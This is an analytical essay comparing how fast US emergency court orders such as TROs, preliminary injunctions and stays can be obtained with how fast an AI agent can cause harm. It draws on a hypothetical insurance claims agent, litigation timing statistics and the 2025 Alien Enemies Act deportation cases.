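# The speed of emergency court orders compared with the pace of AI crises

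## Conflicting orders to an AI system and what an emergency court order is

An emergency court order is an order that a judge makes before trial, sometimes within hours of a request, to prevent harm that a later judgment could not repair. Lawyers call such orders emergency relief, and people have long used them to halt demolitions, deportations and the leaking of trade secrets. They may also be useful in disputes over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions on other systems, with little or no human approval of each step. Several people may claim authority over the same agent and disagree about whether it should keep going. One proposal is to have a court decide. Whether a court can do so in time depends on how long the order takes and how fast the agent works.

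In a hypothetical case, an insurance company uses an AI agent to pay claims. The insurer is the operator, meaning the business or person that runs the model or an agent built on it. The developer, the company that trained the model and can change or withdraw it, finds a fault that makes the agent approve claims it should reject, and tells the agent to stop. The insurer disputes the fault, has contracts that require it to pay on time, and tells the agent to continue. A federal agency then demands that the agent keep paying but hold every claim above $10,000 for a human to check. The agent cannot obey all three of these correction orders, which are instructions to stop, pause, alter, restrict or resume an AI system from someone who claims authority over it.

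The first reason to send the dispute to a judge is how little the agent knows. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave, gives several reasons why a model should hesitate to act on its own judgment. The model often sees only part of the situation, it cannot always check what people tell it or consult anyone, someone may be deceiving it on purpose, and its mistakes can repeat across many conversations. The document's example is a model that discovers fraud by its operator, but the reasons also apply to a model choosing between conflicting orders, any of which might come from an impostor. The developer is not neutral either, since its own order is among those in dispute. A judge can demand sworn evidence from all three parties and can bind the agency as well as the companies.

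One objection is that courts are too slow. A judge needs hours at best, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The agent will also keep acting while the judge reads the papers, so whoever's order it follows in the meantime gets their way until the ruling. A less obvious difficulty is that a judge decides who has a legal right under a contract or statute, not which instruction is wisest. If the developer's terms allow it to suspend the model for any reason, the developer may win even if the suspected fault turns out not to exist.

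Until a judge rules, the agent will do what its developer trained it to do, if the training worked. Under the January 2026 text of Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, Claude should generally side with operators over users when their goals truly conflict, but not where that means, for example, actively harming users. If the parties conflict over safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, because doing nothing is rarely harmful, and should voice any disagreement openly. The constitution gives government no separate rank, but treats regulation as a legitimate influence on Anthropic's decisions. OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets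 the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous version, with a new section asking the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI states that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

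If the claims agent ran on Claude, the developer's stop order would win, provided the agent could tell that the order was genuine. The agency's demand would count for little if it arrived as an email in the agent's inbox, because Claude should treat instructions in emails as information, not commands. This gives an instant answer, but neither the insurer nor the agency has any duty to accept it, and an insurer with its own copy of another model could keep its agent running. The premise that stopping is harmless also looks weaker for an agent halfway through a job. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

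### The orders a US court can make before trial

American courts usually grant nothing until both sides have argued the case and presented their evidence. They make an exception for harm that money cannot repair later. Goldberg (2025), in *Temporary Blocks*, gives the example of a neighbor about to cut down a rare old tree on someone else's land. The owner could win damages later but could not get the tree back.

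This requirement of irreparable harm would be hard to meet in the case of the claims agent, because damages can normally make up for a mistaken payment. Anyone who wanted to stop the agent would have to show that the money could not be recovered, perhaps because it had gone to thousands of strangers who had already spent it. Courts do accept arguments of this kind. When Washington and other states challenged President Trump's 2025 order on birthright citizenship, they told the court that they could never recover the cost of changing their systems, and the judge counted unrecoverable costs among the irreparable harms. The harm must also fall on the party asking for the order, so a developer could not rely on the insurer's losses alone. It would need an injury of its own and a legal claim to support the request.

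The fastest emergency court order is the temporary restraining order (TRO), which requires a party to do something, or refrain from it, for a short time. Courts usually issue a TRO to preserve the status quo while they consider a longer order. In a dispute about an AI agent, the parties may well disagree about what the status quo is. The insurer will describe an agent paying claims as it did last week, while the developer will describe the days before the fault appeared.

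A judge can make a TRO ex parte, that is, at the request of one side without hearing the other. Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions:

- A sworn statement or verified complaint must give specific facts which clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will reach the applicant before the other side can answer.
- The applicant's lawyer must certify in writing what efforts they made to give notice, and why the court should not require it.
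- The order expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge finds good cause to extend it for a similar period or the restrained party agrees to a longer one.

Skipping notice matters most when a warning would itself trigger the harm, as Judge Curtis Collier and two law clerks point out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *When May a Judge Decide a Case Without a Jury?* (2023). An insurer that learned at noon of a 3:00 p.m. hearing could tell its agent to clear the whole queue by 2:30. To protect the restrained party, the applicant usually has to post a bond (the federal government is exempt), and the restrained party can ask the judge to dissolve an ex parte order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. Orders without any notice are uncommon, and most modern TROs follow at least a short hearing.

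A preliminary injunction can last until the court decides the case, which may take months or years. The judge can grant one only after notice to the other side and a chance for it to respond, usually at a hearing with evidence. The applicant has to satisfy a four-factor test:

1. It is likely to win the case in the end.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors it.
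4. The order would serve the public interest.

Judge Collier and the clerks give the same four factors for a TRO, so a TRO mostly saves procedural steps. An applicant who shows serious harm can still lose on the last two factors. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that Navy sonar exercises might hurt marine mammals, but refused to restrict the exercises because the restrictions would harm the Navy more. An insurer could make a similar argument about policyholders waiting for their money.

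A preliminary injunction takes time even in a crisis. After state and local authorities in Alabama beat and arrested civil rights marchers at Selma on March 7, 1965, Martin Luther King went to federal court. The judge held an emergency hearing, took testimony from King, and granted the order ten days after the attack. The court in the birthright citizenship case issued a TRO two days after the states asked for it and a preliminary injunction two weeks after that.

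Speed also makes the first ruling less reliable. Goldberg describes a judge who granted a TRO against the government's resignation offer to federal employees, then dissolved it days later after finding that the court lacked jurisdiction. Another judge granted and extended a TRO that kept the government from bringing home aid workers stationed abroad, then denied a preliminary injunction after full briefing and several hearings. In a dispute over an AI agent, each reversal would mean switching the agent off and on again.

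The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction at once but usually cannot appeal a temporary restraining order (TRO). The standard reasons are that the order will probably expire before an appeal can finish, the judge has seen very little evidence, and a fuller hearing is coming anyway. *Appealing Temporary Restraining Orders*, by Lindley, Bronson and White, traces the rule to something more accidental. Congress created the modern TRO in 1872 as an order that judges made without a hearing. In 1891 it allowed appeals from injunction orders made "upon a hearing", which left TROs out. In 1948 it dropped the hearing requirement from the statute, apparently without anyone noticing what that might mean for TROs, and courts went on refusing the appeals. The paper argues that at least the TROs issued after a hearing, which are the majority, should be open to appeal. Its reading of the statute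 is persuasive, and four Supreme Court justices said in 2025 that the Court should clarify the standard. But the paper concedes that many of these appeals would be moot before any judge reached them.

There are already exceptions, since an appeals court can treat a TRO that works like a preliminary injunction as one, and a judge's delay as a refusal. Otherwise, an insurer whose agent was wrongly halted must persuade the same judge who halted it, or wait up to 14 days, possibly 28.

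A stay temporarily suspends another order or decision, whereas an injunction directs a person's conduct. If the agency put its $10,000 limit into a formal order, the insurer could ask a court to stay it. If a trial judge ordered the insurer to stop the agent, the insurer could ask the appeals court to stay that order. Judges weigh much the same four factors as for an injunction, with the emphasis on likely success and irreparable harm.

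Weighing those factors takes time, so courts also have a faster tool, the administrative stay, which freezes matters for a few hours or days while the judges consider the request. Judges can grant one without forming a view about who is right, which makes it fast but also means that the party who benefits may have a weak case. Trial judges have started issuing orders they call administrative stays as well, and Lindley and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christopher Moore's argument that these are really TROs.

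An expedited appeal is an ordinary appeal on a shortened timetable. Under the standard federal rules, the appealing party has 40 days to file its opening brief after the record is filed, the other side has 30 days to respond, and the appealing party then has 21 days to reply. Briefing can therefore take three months before the case is argued. The court can shorten this to weeks or days, but it decides case by case whether to do so.

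Courts enforce these orders through contempt. A judge can fine a party that disobeys, often by a sum that grows each day, or jail a responsible officer until the party complies. The judge needs clear proof and a clear order, and Rule 65(d) requires every injunction and TRO to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or demands. Such an order is hard to draft for an AI agent. An order to "stop the agent" may leave the insurer free to move the same job to an agent built on another company's model, while an order to stop all automated payments may halt systems that nobody complained about. A contempt motion also requires new papers and another hearing, during which the agent may still be running.

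### The stages of court time

Court time here means the time from the disputed event until an order takes effect in practice. The damage depends on this whole interval, but descriptions of fast courts tend to cover only the part from the filing of the request to the judge's signature.

Getting an emergency order starts with someone noticing that the agent is doing something wrong. Lawyers then prepare a complaint, a motion, a draft order and sworn statements. For the statements, they need a person who can say under oath what the agent is doing and why no one can undo it. Finding that person could be the slow part if even the developer doesn't fully understand the system. The court assigns the case to a judge, normally at random, or to a duty judge outside office hours. Notice and a hearing follow, unless the judge dispenses with them, and then the judge decides.

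The agent can keep running after the judge signs the order. The order binds the insurer and its staff once they actually know of it, but not the agent, since software is not a party to a lawsuit. Somebody has to deliver the order, and then somebody at the insurer with the right credentials has to halt the agent, including any payments it has queued or handed on to other programs. The compliance lag is the part of court time between the making of the order and the stop.

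### Comparing court time with the speed of the harm

The order prevents the harm if court time is shorter than the time to irreversible harm, which is how long a disputed action can run before no one can undo its effects. For example, if an agent is due to delete the only copy of a database at six o'clock, the order must take effect before then to save the data.

Many agents do harm in a stream of small acts instead. If each act is final as soon as it happens, a court can only cut the stream short, and the damage comes to roughly

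harm ≈ rate of harm × court time.

Suppose the claims agent makes 500 disputed payments an hour, none of which can be recovered, and the insurer runs the model on its own servers, beyond the developer's reach. The developer gets a TRO nine hours after the faulty payments begin, and the insurer takes another hour to receive the order and comply. Court time is therefore ten hours, during which the agent makes 500 × 10 = 5,000 disputed payments. These hours are invented, and they are quick for a real case.

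| Stage | Hours | Disputed payments by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 2 | 1,000 |
| Preparing the papers | 3 | 2,500 |
| Assignment to a judge | 1 | 3,000 |
| Notice and hearing | 2 | 4,000 |
| Decision | 1 | 4,500 |
| Service of the order | ½ | 4,750 |
| Compliance | ½ | 5,000 |

The court accounts for only four of the ten hours in this example, so people who complain about slow judges overlook more than half of the delay. Even if the judge ruled as soon as the papers arrived, the agent would already have made 3,000 payments. The order is still worth having, because it prevents 7,000 of the 12,000 payments the agent would make if it ran for a full day.

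The rate matters as much as the time. If the insurer ran ten times as many copies of the agent, the same ten hours would affect 50,000 payments, and everything from noticing to compliance would have to happen within one hour to limit the damage to 5,000. The rate may also rise, since an operator who expects to lose has a reason to speed up.

Being able to reverse payments can reduce the loss more than a quick judge does. If the bank can recall any payment for four hours after sending it, the insurer can retrieve the last four hours' worth when the agent stops. The permanent damage then falls to 500 × (10 − 4) = 3,000 payments, the same saving as with the instant judge. If the recall period is ten hours or more, court time is no longer than the time to irreversible harm, and the loss falls to zero.

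The harm from a mistaken stop also multiplies. If the agent had obeyed the developer at once and there had been no fault, the insurer would have been the one rushing to court, with 500 valid claims going unpaid every hour. It could pay most of them late, with interest, but that might not remedy the harm to a claimant who needed the money that day for an operation.

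## How long emergency rulings usually take

The court in the claims-agent example needed four hours. Some real courts have been about as quick. In the 2025 deportation cases, one order took two hours and another took fourteen, but most emergency rulings take days or weeks.

Nobody seems to publish a general figure for how long US federal trial courts take to rule on a request for a TRO or a preliminary injunction. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts* gives the time from the filing of a civil case to its end, but not the time taken to rule on motions in between. Some narrower figures are sold commercially. For example, LegalMetric's *Nationwide Trademark Preliminary Injunction Report*, which costs $295, gives the time from motion to decision in trademark cases. Free sources give good figures for a few kinds of case and scattered examples for the rest.

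### Federal trial courts

The best free figures come from trade-secret cases, which resemble disputes over AI agents in one useful way, since a secret can't be recalled once it has spread. *Trade Secret Litigation Report 2018* (Bailey, 2018) uses data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina on federal cases that ended between 2009 and mid-2018. Bailey appears to count from the date the case was filed, so the figures overstate the wait when a party asked for the order later.

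| Ruling | Cases | Median time | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRO granted | 627 | 6 days | 2 to 12 days |
| TRO denied | 246 | 12 days | 4 to 34 days |
| Preliminary injunction granted | 709 | 47 days | 20 to 110 days |
| Preliminary injunction denied | 365 | 106 days | 51 to 219 days |

Some of the quick orders were uncontested, since the other side consented to about one in six of the TROs and one in three of the injunctions. The figures are also old. Chicago Lawyer's *Trade Secrets* (2026) has newer Lex Machina data, in which claimants won about 62% of their TRO requests and 55% of their injunction requests, close to Bailey's 68% and 57%. But the article does not report how long the orders took.

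Denials took about twice as long as grants. Perhaps judges grant the obvious requests quickly and spend longer on the doubtful ones, or perhaps courts tend to decide requests that were never urgent slowly and deny them. If the first explanation is right, a dispute between a developer and an operator who can each cite a contract clause would probably be among the slower cases.

Preliminary injunctions take weeks largely because both sides need time to gather evidence. In LexisNexis' *Leading Practitioners Break Down Record Surge in Trade Secret Litigation*, the litigator Jacob Pritt calls an injunction hearing "basically a trial", with live witnesses whose credibility the judge has to assess. Before the hearing, lawyers race to examine devices and accounts and question witnesses under oath. In a dispute about an AI agent, they would also need the agent's logs and probably an expert who could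 explain them.

Lawyers call the Eastern District of Virginia the rocket docket because of its speed. Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal the Fastest Federal Courts in the Nation* traces the nickname to the 1950s, when Judge Walter Hoffman held court on Saturdays and holidays and fined lawyers for being late. Virginia Rocket Docket Blog's *Temporary Restraining Orders and Preliminary Injunctions in the EDVA* (2023) describes a 2023 case in which a judge there decided a citizens' association's motion for a preliminary injunction against the Federal Highway Administration in one week. The judge ordered a response by the sixth day and ruled from the bench on the seventh. The association had waited 15 days after filing its suit to ask for the injunction, so the ruling came about three weeks after the suit began. Temporary restraining orders in three other cases there took 6, 10 and 11 days,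 and the defendant in the ten-day case never appeared.

The same court can also be slow. The blog compares two companies that sued former employees over trade secrets. One filed in Alexandria, where the judge set a telephone hearing for the next business day without being asked and granted a TRO on the sixth day. The other filed in Norfolk and asked for an immediate ex parte hearing because it feared the ten defendants would hide or destroy evidence, but it waited five weeks. The difference was due partly to the judge and partly to procedure, since plaintiffs in Alexandria can put a motion on the court's Friday calendar themselves, while those in Norfolk need permission.

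Challenges to the executive branch since January 2025 have produced many fast rulings, but no average seems to have been published for these either. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck counted 67 cases in which trial judges had ruled on a TRO or preliminary injunction against a new Trump administration policy by late March 2025. Judges granted some relief in 46 of them. He gives no day counts, but no ruling can have taken more than ten weeks, because none of the policies was older than that. A few judges froze matters with an administrative stay, for a couple of days at most, before deciding on a TRO. The preliminary injunction that Anthropic won against the Department of War in 2026 took 17 days.

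Judges have occasionally issued a final judgment in such a case about as fast as others issue a preliminary injunction. RedState's *Federal Judges' Rapid-Fire Rulings Against Trump Admin Are Unlike Anything Seen Before* (2025) reports that one judge issued final judgment 53 days after taking over a case about terminated grants. RedState is a conservative outlet and presents the speed as a fault. It adds that the Supreme Court later criticized the same judge, in another case, for ignoring one of the Court's rulings.

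### Orders against botnets

The fastest routine orders may be those against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. On February 22, 2010, Microsoft sued the operators of Waledac, a botnet thought capable of sending 1.5 billion spam messages a day. The ABA Journal reported that a judge in the Eastern District of Virginia held a private hearing and issued a sealed order the same day. The order required VeriSign, which oversees all web addresses ending in .com, to disable the addresses the botnet used. In 2017 the US government moved against another botnet, Kelihos. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017) has a filing date of April 4, and the temporary restraining order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *United States v. Levashov* (2017) is dated April 5.

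These orders came quickly because nobody argued the other side and the applicants had prepared thoroughly. *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court* (Prince, 2010) reports that Microsoft and its partners had investigated Waledac for months before they filed. The judge therefore ruled in less than a day, but the court proceedings lasted months.

Google's case against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, shows how such an order reaches people outside the lawsuit. A New York judge granted an ex parte TRO on May 30, 2025, and a week later extended it to June 27, using up the 28 days that Rule 65(b) normally allows. A preliminary injunction followed on July 1, according to TechNadu's *Google Sues Operators Behind BadBox 2.0 Botnet Infecting 10 Million Android Devices*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* binds the unknown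 operators, who were likely to ignore it. It also lets Google serve the order on the companies that host the botnet's web addresses and ask them to use their best efforts to block its traffic, shut down its servers and keep quiet until they have finished.

A developer could seek a similar order against the cloud company hosting a disputed AI agent, which might considerably shorten the delay between the order and compliance. But the judge would probably not rule as quickly as in the BadBox case. The court there found no legitimate reason for the defendants to continue, while an insurer with claims to pay has an obvious reason to and would want to be heard.

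### The Supreme Court

A party that loses before a trial judge normally goes to a federal court of appeals next. There seems to be no public figure for how long those courts take to rule on an emergency request. The Supreme Court's timing is much better documented. In *Is the emergency docket really for emergencies?*, Davis counted the days from the first filing to the final order for emergency applications from the start of the 2016-17 term to August 25, 2025. Davis treats death-penalty applications separately, along with applications that a party takes to a second justice after the first has refused, which almost always fail. The rest, which Davis calls substantive, include most requests to block or revive a government policy.

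Substantive applications took 35 days on average in 2016-17 and just over 32 days in 2024-25. The fastest term was 2022-23, when they averaged 14 days, but the Court had only 25 to decide. The next term it had 53, and the average doubled to 28 days. The workload has since stayed high. Vladeck (2026) counts 133 emergency rulings of all kinds by the full Court in the 2025-26 term, compared with about 70 a term roughly five years earlier (*255. Closing the Book on OT2025*).

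A typical application moves faster than these averages suggest. *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis, 2026) covers the complete term and reports a median of 22 days. Its overall average of 36 days looks like a mistake, because it gives the same figure for applications that did not come from the Trump administration, and the administration's own averaged only 21 days. The cases it lists average about 30 days, excluding those the Court deferred for argument. Eight of these cases were applications against the Environmental Protection Agency, which the Court decided together after 79 to 85 days. Without them, the average is about 20 days.

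Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, a broader count that includes rulings by a single justice, shows even shorter times, with a median between 7 and 14 days in every term since 2017-18. Most of those rulings were refusals. In the twelve months to October 2026, the Court and its justices ruled on 292 applications and granted 20.

Getting a response from the other side takes much of the time. Applications took 20 days on average when a justice requested a response and eight when none did. Such requests used to be rare, but since 2022 the justices have made them in 96% of cases. According to Dallas in *Why Supreme Court reporters don’t make early dinner plans*, the usual next steps are that the applicant replies to the response, the justice responsible for that part of the country refers the matter to the full Court, the justices discuss it and vote, and some of them write opinions.

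Some of the delay comes after briefing ends. In the Trump administration's applications that the full Court decided in the second half of 2025, the order came between three and 36 days after the last brief. The longest wait was in the case over sending National Guard troops to Illinois. Writing opinions does not seem to be the main cause of the delay, since Davis found that cases with a written opinion took slightly less time on average (21 days) than cases without one (26 days).

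The wait also varied with the subject of the case. Criminal procedure and civil rights applications averaged 14 to 16 days, while economic ones averaged 51. Davis thinks this reflects which disputes the Court considers urgent. That may be right, but a single group of related cases may account for much of the gap. The five slowest cases in the study were all economic and took 82 to 85 days, which matches the batch of applications against the Environmental Protection Agency. A dispute between an AI developer and a business customer would probably count as economic, but it is hard to tell from these averages how long it would wait.

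A fixed deadline speeds the Court up more reliably. Davis found that death-penalty applications averaged two to six days in every term and that the Court decided most of them within 24 hours. The 2024-25 term was somewhat slower, with the Court denying all 49 applications in the stat pack in a median of three days. Five applications from Jeffrey Hutchinson, a prisoner facing execution, reached the Court over four days, and it ruled on all five on May 1, 2025, evidently because of the execution date. Elections have a similar effect. Four voting disputes that the Court decided in the week before the November 2024 election each took between two and eight days.

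This suggests that a party who can say exactly when the harm will occur, as with the agent due to delete a database at six o'clock, is more likely to get a quick ruling than one who complains of a steady stream of bad payments. The second party may still get some protection while it waits, because a single justice can grant an administrative stay until the Court decides. With a stay in place, a 30-day wait does not mean 30 days of harm. But this kind of stay only helps the side that lost in the lower court.

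### Ordinary lawsuits and the argument that delay decides them

An ordinary civil case takes far longer. In the year to September 2025, the median federal case lasted 15.6 months from filing to disposition, and the 1,462 cases that reached trial took a median of 30.7 months. The first figure is less reliable because the Northern District of Florida alone closed 148,428 of the 355,243 cases, at a median of 47.7 months. Two years earlier, the national median was only 8.7 months, according to U.S. Courts. The median for cases that reached trial has barely changed. Even in the rocket docket, cases that went to trial took 19.3 months.

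Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that delays of this length change how courts rule. One of the first legal questions about generative AI was whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from resolved in the trial court. The industry, however, had grown up around the disputed practice. Four large technology companies planned capital spending for 2026 that would rank 25th among the world's economies. A judge who might have ruled against training in 2023 would now put that industry at risk by doing so. Because the law leaves room for either answer, Wilf-Townsend expects judges to choose the one that does less damage.

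It is hard to show that delay has changed any particular ruling. Wilf-Townsend's main example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge William Alsup found Anthropic liable for piracy but not for training as such, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. But Alsup may have ruled this way because he thought the law permits training, which is the result Wilf-Townsend hopes for.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from ordinary lawsuits. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a preliminary injunction is "a fast form of relief", citing the one Anthropic won. A dispute over a correction order would normally begin with a request for a temporary restraining order (TRO). The argument is much weaker against emergency orders than against trials, because investors cannot build an industry around a practice in six or even 47 days.

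If a judge refuses an emergency order, the case returns to the slower, ordinary schedule. A party asking for an order will struggle to show that it is likely to win when no court has answered the legal question before and both answers are plausible. An operator can also come to depend on an AI agent faster than an economy comes to depend on an industry. An insurer that has used a claims agent for two months may have let go the staff who used to do the work, which would give a judge weighing the hardships a good reason not to order the agent switched off. The developer would therefore do better to ask for the order in the first week.

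Delay can also work against the people deploying AI. Wilf-Townsend notes that health care companies may hold back from using AI tools until they know who is liable for mistakes, and that nobody can tell in advance who will gain from slow courts. This is easier to tell in a dispute over an AI agent, because delay helps the side whose order the agent is already following.

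## Orders made within hours: the deportation cases of 2025

In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration tried to fly Venezuelan detainees to a prison in El Salvador before their lawyers could get to court. The judges acted much faster than the usual figures suggest. One issued an order 100 minutes after learning he had the case, and a broader one that evening. A month later, the Supreme Court halted the removal of another group within eight hours of receiving the request. Even so, more than 100 people entered the prison hours after a judge had told the government to bring them back.

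Both cases arose from the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president detain and expel citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. On Friday, March 14, 2025, President Trump apparently signed a proclamation applying the law to members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The White House did not publish it until the next afternoon, after officials had started putting detainees on planes.

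### J.G.G. v. Trump by the clock

Five of the detainees, all of whom denied belonging to the gang, sued in Washington in the middle of the night. Their lawyers had apparently heard that the proclamation was coming. The case went to Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. His later opinion, *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), gives the times of the day's events, some of them from flight-tracking data.

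| Time on March 15 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | The five detainees file their lawsuit |
| About 8:00 a.m. | Boasberg learns that he has the case |
| 9:40 a.m. | He issues a TRO protecting the five |
| 10:15 a.m. | Their lawyers ask him to protect everyone in the same position |
| Just after 11:00 a.m. | He sets a hearing for 5:00 p.m. |
| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
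| 5:00 p.m. | The hearing begins |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that the government's lawyer can ask about flights |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes leave Harlingen, Texas |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg gives an oral order to return anyone on a plane |
| 7:25 p.m. | He issues the written order |
| 7:36 p.m. | A third plane leaves Harlingen |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The first two planes land in Honduras |
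| Shortly after midnight | They land in El Salvador |

The evening ruling came less than two hours after the hearing began, including a recess of more than half an hour. Most of the delay came earlier. Nearly seven hours passed before any judge knew about the lawsuit, and another six between the scheduling of the hearing and its start. The government had called a hearing premature and asked to wait until Monday. It did not answer when the detainees' lawyers asked whether it would halt removals in the meantime.

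In hindsight, Boasberg could have kept both planes on the ground by freezing all the removals at 11:00 a.m. until he had heard both sides. But he had already acted without hearing from the government to protect the five people he knew about, and the new request covered an unknown number of others. It was reasonable to want the government's answer before freezing every removal. The government used the interval to prepare the planes, which left during a recess Boasberg had called to get information about them.

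The evening order still left enough time to prevent the worst of the harm. When Boasberg spoke, the detainees were in US custody on government-chartered planes, and they stayed there for more than five hours, including several parked in Honduras. The point of no return came after midnight, when the detainees were handed over to Salvadoran forces and the government could say that it no longer held them.

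Word of the order also reached government agencies within minutes. *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry*, a 2026 article in Just Security, quotes emails from a Justice Department lawyer who was watching the hearing by video. At 6:48 p.m., about three minutes after the oral order, the lawyer told the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to return anyone in the air. At 7:18 the lawyer asked them to confirm that no one covered by the order would leave the planes on landing, to "avoid contempt".

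Officials complied quickly with Boasberg's morning order, taking several of the five plaintiffs off planes. They never complied for the passengers on the two evening flights, although they seem to have been able to, since they flew back the women and a Nicaraguan man whom El Salvador refused to accept. The others spent four months in the prison, where their lawyers say guards regularly beat them.

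The third plane is harder to assess. It left 11 minutes after the written order, but the government says everyone aboard was being deported under other laws. ACLU-DC's *Reply to Defendants' Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025), which the detainees' lawyers filed, questions whether officials had sorted the passengers reliably. The government had admitted that the plane carried a man with legal protection against removal to El Salvador.

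### What the order required

The government denied disobeying the court, arguing that the oral order was unenforceable because Boasberg had promised a written one and Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to set out its terms. The written order barred the government from "removing" the detainees but did not mention bringing anyone back. The government said the planes had left US airspace before even the oral order, so the passengers had already been removed. The White House also argued that courts generally have no jurisdiction over the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Just Security's *Is the Trump Administration Deliberately Violating a Federal Court Order?* notes that the White House claimed only that its actions were consistent with the written order and did not mention the oral one.

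The detainees' lawyers replied that an oral order binds the parties as soon as the judge gives it, and that the written order began by referring to the hearing. The government's lawyer had told Boasberg on March 21 that he understood the oral order to take effect at once. The detainees' lawyers also found a March 10 brief in which the government had taken the opposite view of removal, arguing that it is not complete until the person reaches the final destination and the government gives up custody.

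Judges have also disagreed about this. In the D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "removing" could mean expelling people from US territory or surrendering them to another country. Criminal contempt requires a clear order, and courts resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused. Katsas also noted that no transcript of the hearing was available that night. In a later ruling, Judge Justin Walker accepted that the oral order was binding when Boasberg gave it, but thought the narrower written order replaced it 40 minutes later.

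Katsas's argument is a reasonable one against convicting anyone of a crime, but it is much less convincing as a justification for handing over the detainees. The government's lawyers had been emailing Boasberg's chambers all day and could have asked what the order meant while the planes sat in Honduras. Officials received conflicting legal advice. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, said in a sworn declaration that she decided to go ahead after receiving advice that came from senior Justice Department officials. According to Just Security, the lawyers handling the case did not know about that advice. At 8:07 the next morning, when most of the detainees were already in prison, one of the lawyers was still reminding the agencies not to let them off the planes.

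A hurried order to an AI operator could leave the same kind of gap. Suppose a judge forbids the insurer from "making" disputed payments. The insurer stops its claims agent from approving more, but several hundred approved payments are still waiting at the bank. Like the passengers in Honduras, these payments have left the place where the disputed decision was made, but someone can still recall them. The insurer might say that it had already made them. A better order would name the last step that anyone can reverse and forbid the insurer from letting a disputed payment go past that step.

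### The wrong court, and the contempt inquiry

The Supreme Court set aside both of Boasberg's orders on April 7, 23 days after he issued them. It held that the detainees had to use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging detention, and file in the district where the government was holding them, which for the five plaintiffs was southern Texas. The justices split on this point, but all nine agreed that the government must give people notice and a real chance to go to court before removing them under the Act.

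A mistake like this is more likely when a judge has to decide a hard question in one evening. The government had raised the objection at the hearing, and Boasberg ruled on it within about an hour of resuming. Choosing the right court could be just as hard in an AI dispute if the developer, the operator and the servers are in different states and the contract names a fourth state. A party that might need an emergency order would benefit from working out where to file beforehand.

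The government had to obey the order even though it was mistaken. Boasberg relied on the long-standing rule that a party must obey a court order until a court reverses it. The government could have asked him to pause the order while it appealed, but did not. It gave notice of an appeal at 8:37 p.m. and filed its emergency motion at 1:07 a.m., after the planes had reached El Salvador. Katsas considers it unsettled whether a court can punish someone for violating an order that it had no jurisdiction to make.

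On April 16, 2025, Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt. The government could avoid prosecution by taking back custody of the men; otherwise, it had to name those responsible. The appeals court paused that ruling and, on August 8, threw it out by two votes to one. In November the full court let that decision stand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025), although several judges wrote that Boasberg could resume his inquiry.

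He did, and in April 2026 another panel ordered him to end it, again by two votes to one. The full court set that decision aside on June 22 (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*) and heard three hours of argument on September 29. The judges often seemed deeply skeptical of the government's case but gave no sign of when they would rule (Associated Press, 2026, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation*). Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that the government now wants Boasberg to refer Noem for contempt and move on, without involving anyone else. No ruling had appeared by early December, more than 20 months after the flights.

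The threat of contempt therefore did little to make the fast order effective. An ordinary company would probably be more cautious than the federal government, because it can't order prosecutors to stand down or claim control of foreign policy. But some companies may still disobey an order if doing so is profitable enough and punishment is years away.

### A.A.R.P. v. Trump: when waiting counts as refusing

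After the Supreme Court's ruling, detainees had to sue where the government was holding them. A group in northern Texas asked Judge James Hendrix for protection, and he ruled on their first request on April 17. He also told them he would give the government 24 hours to respond to any further emergency request before deciding it. The government had assured him that it would not remove the petitioners without telling the court first.

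The detainees filed again at 12:34 a.m. on April 18 because they believed officials were about to remove people. At 12:48 p.m. their lawyers told Hendrix they would appeal unless he ruled by 1:30, and when he did not, they appealed. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, dismissed the appeal that night, holding that there was nothing to appeal because Hendrix had not refused an injunction.

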